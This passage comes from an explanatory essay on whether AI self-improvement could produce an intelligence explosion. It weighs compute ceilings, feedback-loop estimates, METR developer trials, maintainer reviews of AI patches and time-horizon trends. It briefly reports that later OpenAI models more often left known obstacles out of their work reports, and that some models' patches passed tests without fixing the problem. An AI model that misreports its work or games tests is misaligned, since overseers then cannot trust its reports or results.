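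Some evidence from late 2026 supports a ceiling. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), by Fortnow's co-author Bill Gasarch, describes two new results showing that certain problems are hard. Anthropic and OpenAI both proved that VP ≠ VNP, the counterpart of P ≠ NP for calculations made up of additions and multiplications. OpenAI also proved that any method built from ordinary arithmetic needs at least *n*^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions to multiply two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers, the operation on which neural networks spend most of their computing time. An OpenAI method from the month before comes close to this limit for very large tables, so little further gain is possible there.

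Gasarch had not considered that anyone might prove such a limit. But the limit applies to only one operation. Developers can also make AI more efficient by finding designs that need fewer multiplications or get more out of each one, and the proof doesn't limit either approach.

### How far away the ceiling is

A ceiling would stop AI from becoming vastly more intelligent than people only if it were close to human level. Yudkowsky calls the view that any ceiling would be enough "bounded, therefore harmless", and compares it to wearing a fireproof suit near a supernova because the supernova is not infinitely hot. Chalmers accepted that physics and computation may limit intelligence, but thought it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to the limit.

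Davidson and Houlden tried to estimate the distance to the ceiling. They start from the first AI system that can do all of AI research and ask how much more capable better software could make it with the same training compute. They measure the answer in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

Davidson and Houlden first compare AI with human learning. If the brain does 10¹⁵ calculations a second, a person does about 10²⁴ in the first thirty years of life. They assume that training the AI system takes about 10²⁸ calculations, which makes people four orders of magnitude more efficient. Both figures are uncertain, so they use a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

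They then ask how much better than human learning the best possible learning could be, and list seven sources of improvement:

| Source of improvement | Estimated gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Much more data for the size of the network | 10 to 100,000 times |
| A larger share of the data relevant to the job | at least 3 to 10 times |
| Better explanations and examples | at least 3 times, plausibly 300 |
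| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
| Better learning algorithms than evolution found | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times |

The first is the largest and shows how the reasoning works. The brain has about 10¹⁴ connections, and Davidson and Houlden suppose that it takes in one piece of data a second, or about 10⁹ in thirty years. A common rule for language models is to train on about twenty pieces of data for every weight. By that rule, a brain-sized network should get two million times as much data as a person does. A smaller network with more data might then match the brain with tens of thousands of times less computation. But nobody knows whether this rule applies to brains.

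Multiplying the low figures gives about 4 orders of magnitude, and the high ones about 14. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 seemed extreme and might count some gains twice, so they reduced it to 10. Adding the gap between AI and human learning gives a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. The compute used to train AI, adjusted for better software, has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, the ceiling would be 6 to 16 years away, though AI could reach it much sooner in an intelligence explosion.

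Even the low end would take AI well past human ability. Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate by Greenblatt that a gain of six orders of magnitude would let a company run a thousand times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast. Each would also be about three times as far ahead of the best human expert as that expert is of a typical one.

Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their estimate rests on a lot of guesswork. The largest historical gain they could find was about two orders of magnitude over three years, in the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2. The gains in the table may also overlap more than the estimate allows for, or some may not be achievable with the chips companies have. But they think the true gains from better learning algorithms and freedom from the brain's constraints could plausibly exceed their upper figures.

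Even a distant ceiling could affect a takeoff early on. Davidson and Houlden assume that *r* falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the ceiling. Their central estimate is that *r* starts at 1.2, so it drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance to the ceiling, and progress then begins to slow. If the ceiling is eleven orders of magnitude away, in the middle of their range, this happens after slightly less than two. But they warn that returns could easily fall much sooner, or hold up until software has almost reached its limit.

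## The case that the feedback is real but too weak

AI can speed up AI research without starting a runaway process. Critics who expect this outcome accept that AI is improving AI, but they doubt that each gain adds enough to sustain the next, because improvements get harder to find.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Before AI did much research, economists had measured how much harder progress was becoming in other fields. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues studied Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Keeping up that pace in the 2010s took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

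By itself, this is weak evidence against an intelligence explosion, though sceptics can cite it. Over those four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled about four times, so the transistor count doubled roughly five times for each doubling of effort. If AI software had the same ratio, *r* would be about 5, far above the threshold of 1. People still did most of the chip research, so better chips did not lead to runaway progress.

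The economics writer Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, reports similar evidence from AI itself. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress costs more research money than the last. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. But rising costs do not show that *r* is below 1, because each doubling of efficiency costs more than the last even when *r* is well above 1.

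### Measuring the loop

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, built a model of how much each gain in AI capability adds to the next. They ask whether AI progress could keep getting faster even if companies added no people or chips, which they call "self-sustaining acceleration". Their loop has three links:

1. Research makes algorithms more efficient, so it takes less compute to train a model of a given ability.
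2. With better algorithms, the same amount of training compute produces a more capable model.
3. A more capable model adds to research effort, which also includes people's work and the compute for experiments.

Each link has an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Multiplying the three elasticities gives the strength of the loop. If the strength is 0.5, a 1% gain in efficiency eventually leads to a further 0.5%, then 0.25%, and the gains shrink towards zero. If it is above 1, each round adds more than the last, and progress speeds up without outside help. Even then, progress need not become infinite in a finite time, since Ord describes a class of faster-than-exponential growth that never does.

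For the first link, Cunningham and colleagues divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort to get a version of *r*. They use an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Staff and computing capacity have also grown about threefold a year, so the result is 1.

The second link uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. In past models, each doubling of training compute added about 4.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling the efficiency of the algorithms adds the same amount.

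There is almost no evidence on the third link, so they calculated how strong it would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. Each extra point on the index would need to raise research effort by at least about 15%.

This figure follows from a year of progress in which algorithms become three times as efficient and models gain about seven points as a result. To keep up that pace, research effort must also triple. It will if each point increases research effort by slightly more than 15%, compounded.

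Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Under this model, Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues gauge how close companies are by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its coding agent, Claude Code. The newer model scores 16 points higher. Studies from early 2025 had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive, but Anthropic staff surveyed in 2026 said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point.

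If each point raises research effort by 9%, a year's gain of seven points multiplies it by about 1.8, and people and chips have to supply the rest of the tripling. The loop's strength is just under 0.6, so it would need to be almost twice as strong to sustain itself.

In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the economists call the calculation "very loose" and a first draft. They do not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

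### Naam's larger gap

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. Naam still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology has, and warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

As Smith summarises the reasoning, OpenAI's own data suggests that AI can so far automate only short stretches of the research process. Because AI research has diminishing returns, each increase in capability should speed up research by less than the one before. Accelerating progress would then take exponentially more compute and money. Naam also sees no sign that progress has accelerated yet.

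Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. A company with 2,000 employees that doubled its staff every year would have about two million after ten years. Hiring cannot continue at that rate for long, so progress will slow unless AI labour or something else makes up the difference.

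The claim that progress has not accelerated is harder to defend. Garicano and Imas share Naam's doubts about an explosion but found an acceleration. METR also found one at Anthropic in late 2025 and guessed that AI caused most of it.

Naam credits Cunningham and colleagues' model in a chart of the loop's strength, but finds a gap about three to six times as large as theirs. The input most likely to explain this difference is how much research effort each point of capability adds.

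Cunningham and colleagues give two reasons to think their own figure of 9% is too high. First, they consider the fourfold uplift very likely to be an overestimate, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. Second, research depends on chips for experiments as well as people's work, so if people become four times as productive while the supply of chips stays the same, research speeds up by less than four times. One estimate from 2024 puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model.

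The table shows how many times stronger the loop would have to be under different assumptions, with the other two links unchanged.

| Uplift gained over the 16 points | If all research effort rises by that much | If only people's work does, and it counts for a third of effort |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.8 times stronger | 5 times stronger |
| 2 times | 3.6 times stronger | 11 times stronger |
| 1.4 times | 7 times stronger | 22 times stronger |

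Cunningham and colleagues found the top left figure. The gap is close to Naam's if the uplift is between two and four times and people's work counts for a third of research effort. Counting people's work as a third seems more realistic than treating the whole research process as four times as productive, so on this input the evidence favours the larger gap.

A higher return to research could move the result in the other direction. Cunningham and colleagues also list Anson Ho's estimate that, counting all stages of training, algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. If research effort still only triples, the return to research is about 2.1 instead of 1. With a fourfold uplift across all research, the loop's strength would be about 1.2, enough for the loop to sustain itself.

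But research effort has probably been growing faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If this increase in AI labour caused the faster progress, the return to research would be lower than 2.1. Published figures are therefore consistent with a feedback loop that already sustains itself, one that is more than twenty times too weak to do so, or anything in between.

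### How this fits with an *r* above 1

Chan and colleagues forecast an intelligence explosion from estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9, which seems to contradict Naam. Much of the conflict comes from differences in how much of the research AI is doing.

Their forecast assumes that AI does all the research, so doubling the software's efficiency doubles the research workforce. Today a doubling adds much less. With the fourfold uplift that Anthropic staff reported, it raises research effort by about 48%. If the return to research is 1, a loop as weak as Naam's implies an increase of only about 7 to 15%.

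Multiplying the more favourable of these smaller gains by a higher *r* of 1.9 gives a loop strength of about 1.1, barely above the threshold. Naam's range gives less than 0.4. So the loop can be weak today even if *r* is above 1, as long as people and experiments still account for most of the research effort.

Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence*, argues that diminishing returns would remain even if AI did all the research and coding. That is true, but *r* already accounts for them. To rule out acceleration under full automation, Naam would have to show that *r* will fall below 1 or that a doubling of efficiency will continue to add much less than a doubling of research effort.

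### Whether the loop will strengthen

Cunningham and colleagues expect the link from capability to research effort to get stronger. They point out that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

An average over 16 points can hide such a change. Suppose the first 12 points doubled researchers' productivity and the last four doubled it again. The average would still be 9% per point, but each of the last four points would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Nobody has shown that this happened. A company could test this by measuring the research speed of similar teams that use successive models.

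Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the link from spending. Data on the trade-off between training better models and running existing ones for longer suggests that raising the index by one point is worth about as much as enlarging the AI workforce by 15 to 30%. Multiplying that percentage by the share of research spending that pays for AI labour gives the increase in total research effort.

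The loop would sustain itself once AI labour made up about half of research spending under the most favourable estimate, or nearly all of it under the least favourable. AI's current share is probably still low, though no company has published it. The range of 15 to 30% combines two older studies of different tasks, so the calculation is more useful for showing what to measure than for predicting when the loop would become self-sustaining.

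It also shows why full automation might not be enough. If AI replaced every human researcher but most of the budget still went to experiments, the feedback loop would be stronger than it is today but might remain below the threshold.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects the loop to strengthen abruptly. He thinks AI systems as good as the best human AI researchers are at most a couple of years away and might arrive within months. Those systems would lead to AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. Earlier in 2026, he had thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away.

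Patel compares AI research with mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 OpenAI's AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Someone measuring AI's value to mathematicians in 2023 would have had little warning of this. In a passage quoted by Smith, Patel argues that AI research suits AI for the same reasons mathematics does. Much of it consists of working persistently through easy improvements and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, and developers can check the results and let models practise thousands of times.

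The comparison is weaker for choosing which designs to try at full scale, because checking the choice may take a long training run. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with work that is easy to verify, and think this could produce a "growth spurt" that later fades. For example, if a piece of code already uses half of a chip's capacity, no improvement can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. Even without such a ceiling, any part of training that isn't improving limits the overall gain, as Amdahl's law describes.

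More agents may not prevent a spurt from fading. Naam thinks that running many agents in parallel lets a company solve more problems sooner, but that the benefit shrinks very quickly when the aim is to solve harder ones. If that remains true, doubling the number of agents adds less than the growth models assume. Naam acknowledges that there is little experimental data and that the returns may change.

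The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that automating every research task would cause a sudden jump. He expects people to hand AI any task they can specify and to remain responsible for the work between those tasks, which is essential but hard to put into words. He bases this partly on software engineering, where AI now writes practically all the code at many companies. Those companies release software moderately faster, but it is unclear whether their users are much better off.

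Narayanan also describes a "production-progress paradox", in which by most measures science as a whole has been slowing down even as individual scientists produce more. AI could worsen the slowdown if everyone relies on similar models and their ideas become more alike. A survey in which staff say they work four times as fast would not detect such a slowdown.

These are good reasons not to equate uplift with progress, but they are weaker as predictions about full automation, because Narayanan's examples come from organisations where people still do the work between tasks. He accepts that AI may soon overcome some of its current limits in creativity and judgement, and he treats a process without people as a separate case that governments may need to regulate.

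### What a point on the index is worth

Some evidence of diminishing returns depends on the chart's scale. If every doubling of compute adds 4.5 points, a graph of points against spending gets steadily flatter. The same data form a straight line when spending is on a logarithmic scale, and neither graph shows how useful the next point will be.

A small improvement in a score can make a large practical difference. Suppose an AI agent works through a project of 100 steps and any uncorrected mistake ruins the result. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time completes about 13% of such projects. At 99%, it completes about 37%, nearly three times as many.

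Cunningham and colleagues avoid part of this problem because rescaling the index does not change the strength of the loop. If each point were half as large, a doubling of efficiency would add twice as many points, but each point would add half as much research effort, so the two changes would cancel out.

But the index still has to measure abilities that matter for AI research. Models may improve much faster at narrow, easily checked tasks than at the judgement needed to find a new approach. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broader ones that are valuable in the rest of the economy. In their model, the narrow capabilities can accelerate while the broad ones do not. A general index could underestimate this feedback by averaging in unrelated skills, or overestimate it if companies train their models for the tests.

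### Fast progress below the threshold

A loop that cannot sustain itself can still speed up progress a lot while companies keep adding people and chips. A loop with a strength of 0.5 eventually doubles every gain from those resources. In general, progress in the model settles at 1 ÷ (1 − *L*) times its speed without the loop, where *L* is the loop's strength. This holds only if *L* stays the same and the outside resources keep growing at a constant rate.

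| Strength of the loop | Factor by which it falls short | Eventual speed compared with no loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.1 times |
| 0.2 | 5 | 1.25 times |
| 0.56 | 1.8 | 2.3 times |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 5 times |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 10 times |

If Naam's figures stay constant, AI adds 10 to 25% to the pace of progress. With the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues, it more than doubles the pace, though the loop doesn't sustain itself in either case. A feedback strength of 0.9 would make progress ten times as fast, which could fit years of advances into months, but only while the supply of people and chips kept growing.

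That supply also depends partly on AI, because better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues leave this economic loop out of their calculation because it is slower, so the table understates the total feedback. Much of the money now comes from investors, who decide based on expected revenue. If they lost confidence, progress could slow even if the models were still improving.

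## How well AI debugs and maintains large systems

The strength of the feedback loop depends heavily on how much a more capable model adds to research. If the engineers are right about complexity, such a model adds less than coding tests suggest, because someone has to debug and maintain everything it writes. Since 2025, METR and others have tested this on real programs.

### Experienced developers with and without AI

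From February to June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The developers recorded how long each task took. Random assignment should have made the two sets of tasks about equally hard, so any difference in time should come from the AI.

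Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), according to a later update by METR (2026). Yet they thought AI was making them faster, as Bowley (2026) points out in *METR's developer productivity research*. Perhaps they noticed the typing they avoided more than the time they spent reading and correcting the AI's output.

The slowdown supports the engineers' view that writing code is only a small part of working on a large program. But it applies to the tools of early 2025, and to people who knew their projects well and so may have had less to gain from help.

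METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. The developers had a median of ten years' experience and worked on more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories.

| Group | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of the same developers, second trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
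| 47 new developers, second trial | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The estimates suggest that AI went from hindering these developers to helping them within about a year, though both of the later intervals include no effect. The new developers came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones. If complexity were the main obstacle, AI should have helped them more than it helped the original group, but the estimates show a smaller benefit for them. That difference could easily be due to chance, since only ten developers returned.

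METR considers the second trial unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of participants said they kept some tasks out of the study because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it.

Leaving a few tasks of this kind out of a study can hide much of the benefit. Suppose AI shortens each of nine ten-hour tasks by one hour and cuts a tenth task from twenty hours to two. The developer saves about 25% of the total time, but a study of only the first nine tasks would show a saving of 10%.

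METR also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50 for the second trial, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Some developers ran agents on several tasks at once, so they could not easily say how long each task took. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates, but calls the data "only very weak evidence" about how much larger. Bowley criticises online posts that presented the 18% as a new finding.

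*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. So although developers in the first trial misjudged whether AI was helping them overall, those in the second had some idea of where it would help most. This makes it more likely that the tasks they withheld from the trial were ones with large gains. The developer who gained most was about 25% faster.

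METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the speedup from recent models as material. METR may next assign each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. That would stop developers from choosing which tasks to submit, but even more of the keenest AI users might refuse to join.

### Code that passes its tests

Developers still have to decide whether AI-written code is good enough to keep. Companies often report their models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from twelve open-source projects. The model gets a description of the problem and the project's code from before the fix. According to Epoch AI, two sets of automated tests grade the model's change, or "patch". The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second already passes on the old code and should still pass if the patch hasn't broken anything those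 tests cover.

Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu and two colleagues at METR (2026) asked whether the people who maintain these projects would accept such patches. They recruited four maintainers from three of the projects: scikit-learn, a machine learning library; Sphinx, which produces documentation; and pytest, which runs tests. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five AI models dating from mid-2024 to September 2025, along with 47 human-written patches that the projects had adopted. They did not know which patches came from AI.

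The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although all of them had already passed a real review. Reviewers disagree and standards change, so Whitfill and colleagues scored the models relative to that 68%, with an acceptance rate of 34% counting as 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

Some of the rejected patches did not solve the problem, and some broke other code in the project. The tests are supposed to catch both faults. Other patches worked but were badly written, for example too long or inconsistent with the project's conventions.

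The failures became less serious with newer models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches that passed without properly fixing the problem. They accepted hardly any more patches from Claude 4 Opus than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of Claude 4 Opus's failures were working patches with poor code, where the older model had failed the tests. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved code quality.

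Whitfill and colleagues do not conclude that AI can't write acceptable code. The models had one attempt, whereas people normally revise their work after a review, and better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The maintainers also couldn't run their usual automated checks. They did make one allowance for AI by agreeing not to reject patches that didn't include their own tests.

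Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that people often write a test with one particular fix in mind, so it may reject a different fix that works equally well. This does not seem to have affected the merge study much. Maintainers looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid patch for only one problem.

Rejected patches waste time because someone has to read each one to find out whether it is good. Suppose a maintainer could write a fix in four hours or review an AI patch in one, and half of the AI's patches are acceptable. The maintainer reviews two patches on average to find an acceptable one, which saves two hours. If each review takes two hours, the AI saves no time. But if 80% of patches are acceptable, the maintainer needs only 1.25 reviews on average, which take two and a half hours even at two hours each. A fairly small improvement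 in patch quality can therefore determine whether the AI saves time.

The best models of early 2025 could solve 40 to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, so it was surprising that they slowed developers down in the first trial. Whitfill and colleagues say the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers makes the slowdown slightly less surprising.

The gap also affects estimates based on code output. METR researcher Kwa (2026) infers how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers from the growth in the amount of code they produce, assuming each line is as good and as concise as before 2025. If AI writes wordier code, the same amount of code represents less work.

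It is less clear whether the gap is widening. Test scores rose about 10 percentage points a year faster than maintainers' approval rates. But among models that were the best available at release, the difference was about 4 points a year, with a very large margin of error.

The merge study also provides little evidence about large changes, because the human fixes in its sample changed about 17 lines on average. Scikit-learn is a large program, but a 17-line repair to it is a small job, and whoever reported the problem has already worked out what needs fixing.

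### Bugs that took researchers days

OpenAI has tested its models on harder bugs. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), it collected 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve. Such bugs waste computing power and delay results, so a model that could fix them quickly would speed up AI research directly.

GPT-6 Astra scored 78%, or 32 of the 41 bugs. This was meaningfully better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but still below the level OpenAI treats as a sign of "High" capability for AI self-improvement.

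The nine or so remaining bugs show that experienced researchers can still solve problems that the model cannot. But the comparison favours people, because OpenAI chose only bugs that its researchers had already solved. The test therefore excluded any bugs that the model could have solved but the researchers could not.

In one of OpenAI's security tests, GPT-6 Astra looked for weaknesses in an operating system with extra protections. It found several that nobody had known about, and within 12 hours it had used one to complete a working attack. It then wrote reports and patches for the system's maintainers.

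Irregular, a security company, tested GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. The model solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, though neither solved any of the seven hardest.

An operating system is the kind of large, old program that engineers have in mind when they talk about complexity, so finding flaws that its developers had overlooked is strong evidence that AI can search such a program well. Maintenance is harder in one respect, since an attacker can use any flaw that works, while a maintainer usually has to find the cause of a particular fault. An attack also gives clear feedback, because it either succeeds or fails.

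OpenAI expects progress in debugging to be an early sign of wider research ability. Many bugs require searching through huge amounts of code and experimental records but no new infrastructure, which suits current models. In the system card, OpenAI is more cautious about large-scale research. GPT-6 Astra sped up the training of a small language model more than its predecessor did, but OpenAI says this does not show that it could design and run the training of a frontier model.

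The answer changed again within three months. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in November 2026 OpenAI judged GPT-6.2 Astra to have reached the High level. That rating covers AI research as a whole, so it does not show which kinds of bug the model still cannot fix.

OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from reports on their work. For maintenance, this could matter as much as the ability to fix bugs. If an agent works around a fault without reporting it, the next person or agent may build on the faulty part and spend days rediscovering the problem.

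### What success half the time means

According to Chan and colleagues, the best AI systems could complete only tasks of a few seconds in 2023, but can now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours or days.

METR tracks this growth with a measure called the time horizon. It times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then estimates the task length at which a given model succeeds half the time. A model with a 50% time horizon of eight hours completes about half of the tasks that take a person eight hours, and tends to do better on shorter tasks and worse on longer ones. The model itself may take far less than eight hours.

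The time horizon used to double every seven months, or grow 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post about METR's revised figures from early 2026, put the doubling time for models since 2024 at about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. After two years, the faster rate gives time horizons about ten times as long as the older rate. The post's author expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027 because companies could not keep increasing the compute for reinforcement learning so quickly. The three-month doubling time that Chan and colleagues gave in September 2026 shows no such slowdown, but it is an average since 2024, so it might not reveal a recent one.

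A 50% success rate sounds too low to be useful, and for some work it is. Imagine a project made up of ten tasks, each of which the model completes half the time. If every task has to succeed at the first attempt, the project has about a one in a thousand chance. The chance rises steeply if someone can recognise a failure and let the model try again:

| Attempts allowed at each task | Chance of completing one task | Chance of completing all ten |
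|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 88% | 26% |
| 5 | 97% | 73% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 99% |

This assumes that a failed attempt is bad luck, but often the model lacks some knowledge or skill and will fail the same way every time. If it always completes five of the ten tasks and never completes the others, the project will fail no matter how many times the model tries.

Trying again also helps only if the agent has a reliable way to check its work. In the merge study, about half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough for the maintainers. An agent that keeps trying until the tests pass will stop at such a patch and go on to the next task, because it has no sign that anything is wrong.

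Software is more forgiving than many other kinds of work. A reader of *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that results in software are fairly easy to verify and that a team with good backups can usually undo a mistake. When failures are expensive or hard to notice, people need a model that succeeds much more than half the time.

METR therefore also estimates an 80% time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds four times out of five. Another reader thought this measure had stopped growing after GPT-4, then risen quickly, then returned to its earlier, slower pace after OpenAI's o3 model in 2025. The 50% and 80% figures used to grow together. If the 80% figure now grows more slowly, the length of tasks that models complete half the time is increasing faster than the length they complete reliably, as the engineers would expect.

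Measurement error may also explain part of the difference. Some METR staff suspected that noise had inflated the latest 50% figures, including the one for Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and METR reported in early 2026 that even its expanded set was nearly too easy for the best models. When a model solves almost every task, the estimate depends on a few of the longest ones, so one or two lucky results can change it greatly.

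Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers more than coding, also roughly doubled in speed in early 2024, which provides some independent support for the faster trend. But a general index cannot show whether AI is getting better at maintaining large programs.

METR's time horizon can't show how well AI maintains large systems, because it measures tasks by how long they take people, not by the size of the system involved. Writing a small game from scratch might take a person forty hours and involve no old code. Changing one line in a bank's payment system might also take forty hours, nearly all of it spent finding out which other parts depend on that line. A model could do well at the first job and badly at the second. The measured time also depends on who does the task. METR mostly used contractors, and a job that takes an outsider a day may take the person who wrote the program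 an hour.

### Projects that last for weeks

The engineers' argument concerns the cumulative effect of many changes. Suppose each change an agent makes works but adds a little unnecessary code. No test would fail, but a year later every new feature might take twice as long because the agent has to read more code and check more interactions. METR's trials and the merge study examine one task at a time, so neither could measure this slowdown.

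The rejections for poor code make such a decline more plausible. Maintainers insist on consistent style and short patches partly because someone will have to change the code again. Accepting the patches that worked but were badly written would have left the projects with code that is harder to maintain.

Some of those standards exist because people find untidy code tiring to read, which may be less of a problem for agents. Whitfill and colleagues note that maintainers' standards may change as agents write and review more of the code. But duplicated or wordy code is a problem for agents too, because it fills more of a model's context window, the limited amount of text it can work with at once.

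When a coding agent's context window fills up during a long debugging session, the agent has usually summarised its earlier work and continued from the summary, which may leave out the detail that explains the bug. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced a method that lets its Codex coding agent keep earlier material and retrieve it when needed. This addresses a specific cause of failure on long projects, but it helps only if the agent identifies what it needs to look up.

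People who have used GPT-6 Astra for real work are enthusiastic. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, had early access and used more than 20 billion tokens on practical tasks. It described the model as one of a new class that are "fully capable AI Engineers". In OpenAI's announcement, John Crepezzi of the trading firm Jane Street says the model's code needs less iteration before it is ready for production.

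If that holds more widely, newer models have improved where the merge study found models lacking. But customers featured in a company's announcement are unlikely to be critical, and METR's first trial showed that even experienced developers can be wrong about whether AI is saving them time.

### How much of the complexity argument survives

The results count most against the claim that AI will get lost in large programs. GPT-6 Astra solved most of a set of bugs that had occupied experts for hours or days, and found operating system flaws that the system's maintainers had missed. An engineer could still say that the remaining bugs are the ones that matter, since a single unsolved bug can stop a project. But if AI handles the rest, people have more time for those bugs.

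Kernighan's remark about debugging is harder to test. It is about programmers who write code at the limit of their ability, whereas researchers had already understood and fixed all the bugs in OpenAI's set. A better test would use bugs from code that the strongest models wrote themselves. If each new model fixed a smaller share of its own bugs than the last one did, Kernighan's problem would slow self-improvement. If the share stayed the same or rose, models would be learning to debug at least as quickly as they learn to write complicated code.

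The merge study gives some support to the idea that complexity builds up unless someone works to reduce it. At least until late 2025, models that could make a program work often left its code in a state its maintainers would not accept. The study also shows models getting better at producing acceptable code, so agents may be able to reduce the complexity themselves.

Brooks's distinction between essential and accidental work has held up fairly well. Every task in SWE-bench Verified comes with a description of what is wrong, and the people in METR's trials chose their own tasks. These tests don't measure how well a model decides what a program should do, or which of a hundred possible changes is worth making. A model could score perfectly on them and still be poor at choosing a direction for research.

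Evidence about particular models goes out of date quickly. The newest model in the merge study came out in September 2025. If the time horizon has kept doubling every three to four months, it has grown 13- to 32-fold in the fifteen months since. METR's first trial is older still, and its 19% slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. The lesson that people misjudge their own speed may last longer, because it doesn't depend on how strong the model is.

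AI's reliability may not improve as fast as the length of the tasks it can complete. For self-improvement, the crucial measurement is how difficult each change becomes as a program ages. A company could let agents develop a large program through twenty releases, without human repairs, and record how much compute each new feature takes and how many old features it breaks. A second team of agents could do the same while devoting a fifth of its effort to simplification. If these measures rose for both teams, it would mean that complexity slows AI much as it slows people. If they stayed flat for the second team, upkeep would take a fixed share of the work, and AI research could keep accelerating.

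## Whether computing power, data and waiting time hold research back

An AI system that wrote and maintained flawless code would still have to test which of its ideas work. It would need chips to run experiments, time for them to finish and data that may not exist yet. Greater intelligence would not automatically provide any of these. Millions of AI systems working together may also spend much of their effort on the same few ideas.

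### How far thinking can replace computing

Researchers often can't tell whether a change to a model will help until they train one with it. A sceptic may therefore expect that a company that adds millions of AI researchers but no chips will end up with a long queue of untested ideas. Proponents answer that better researchers would choose better experiments and so need fewer of them.

Economists describe such cases by asking whether two inputs are substitutes or complements. Gas and electric heating are substitutes, since more of one makes up for less of the other. Left and right shoes are complements, since extra left shoes are useless without right ones. The constant-elasticity formula covers both cases and everything in between:

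*Y* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here *K* is compute, *L* is research labour and *Y* is the pace of software progress, and all three start at 1. The two halves give the inputs equal weight. The number ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is above 0, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can produce any pace on a fixed stock of chips. This is also true at 0, where the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. If ρ is below 0, the inputs are complements, and a fixed stock of chips limits the pace however much labour is added.

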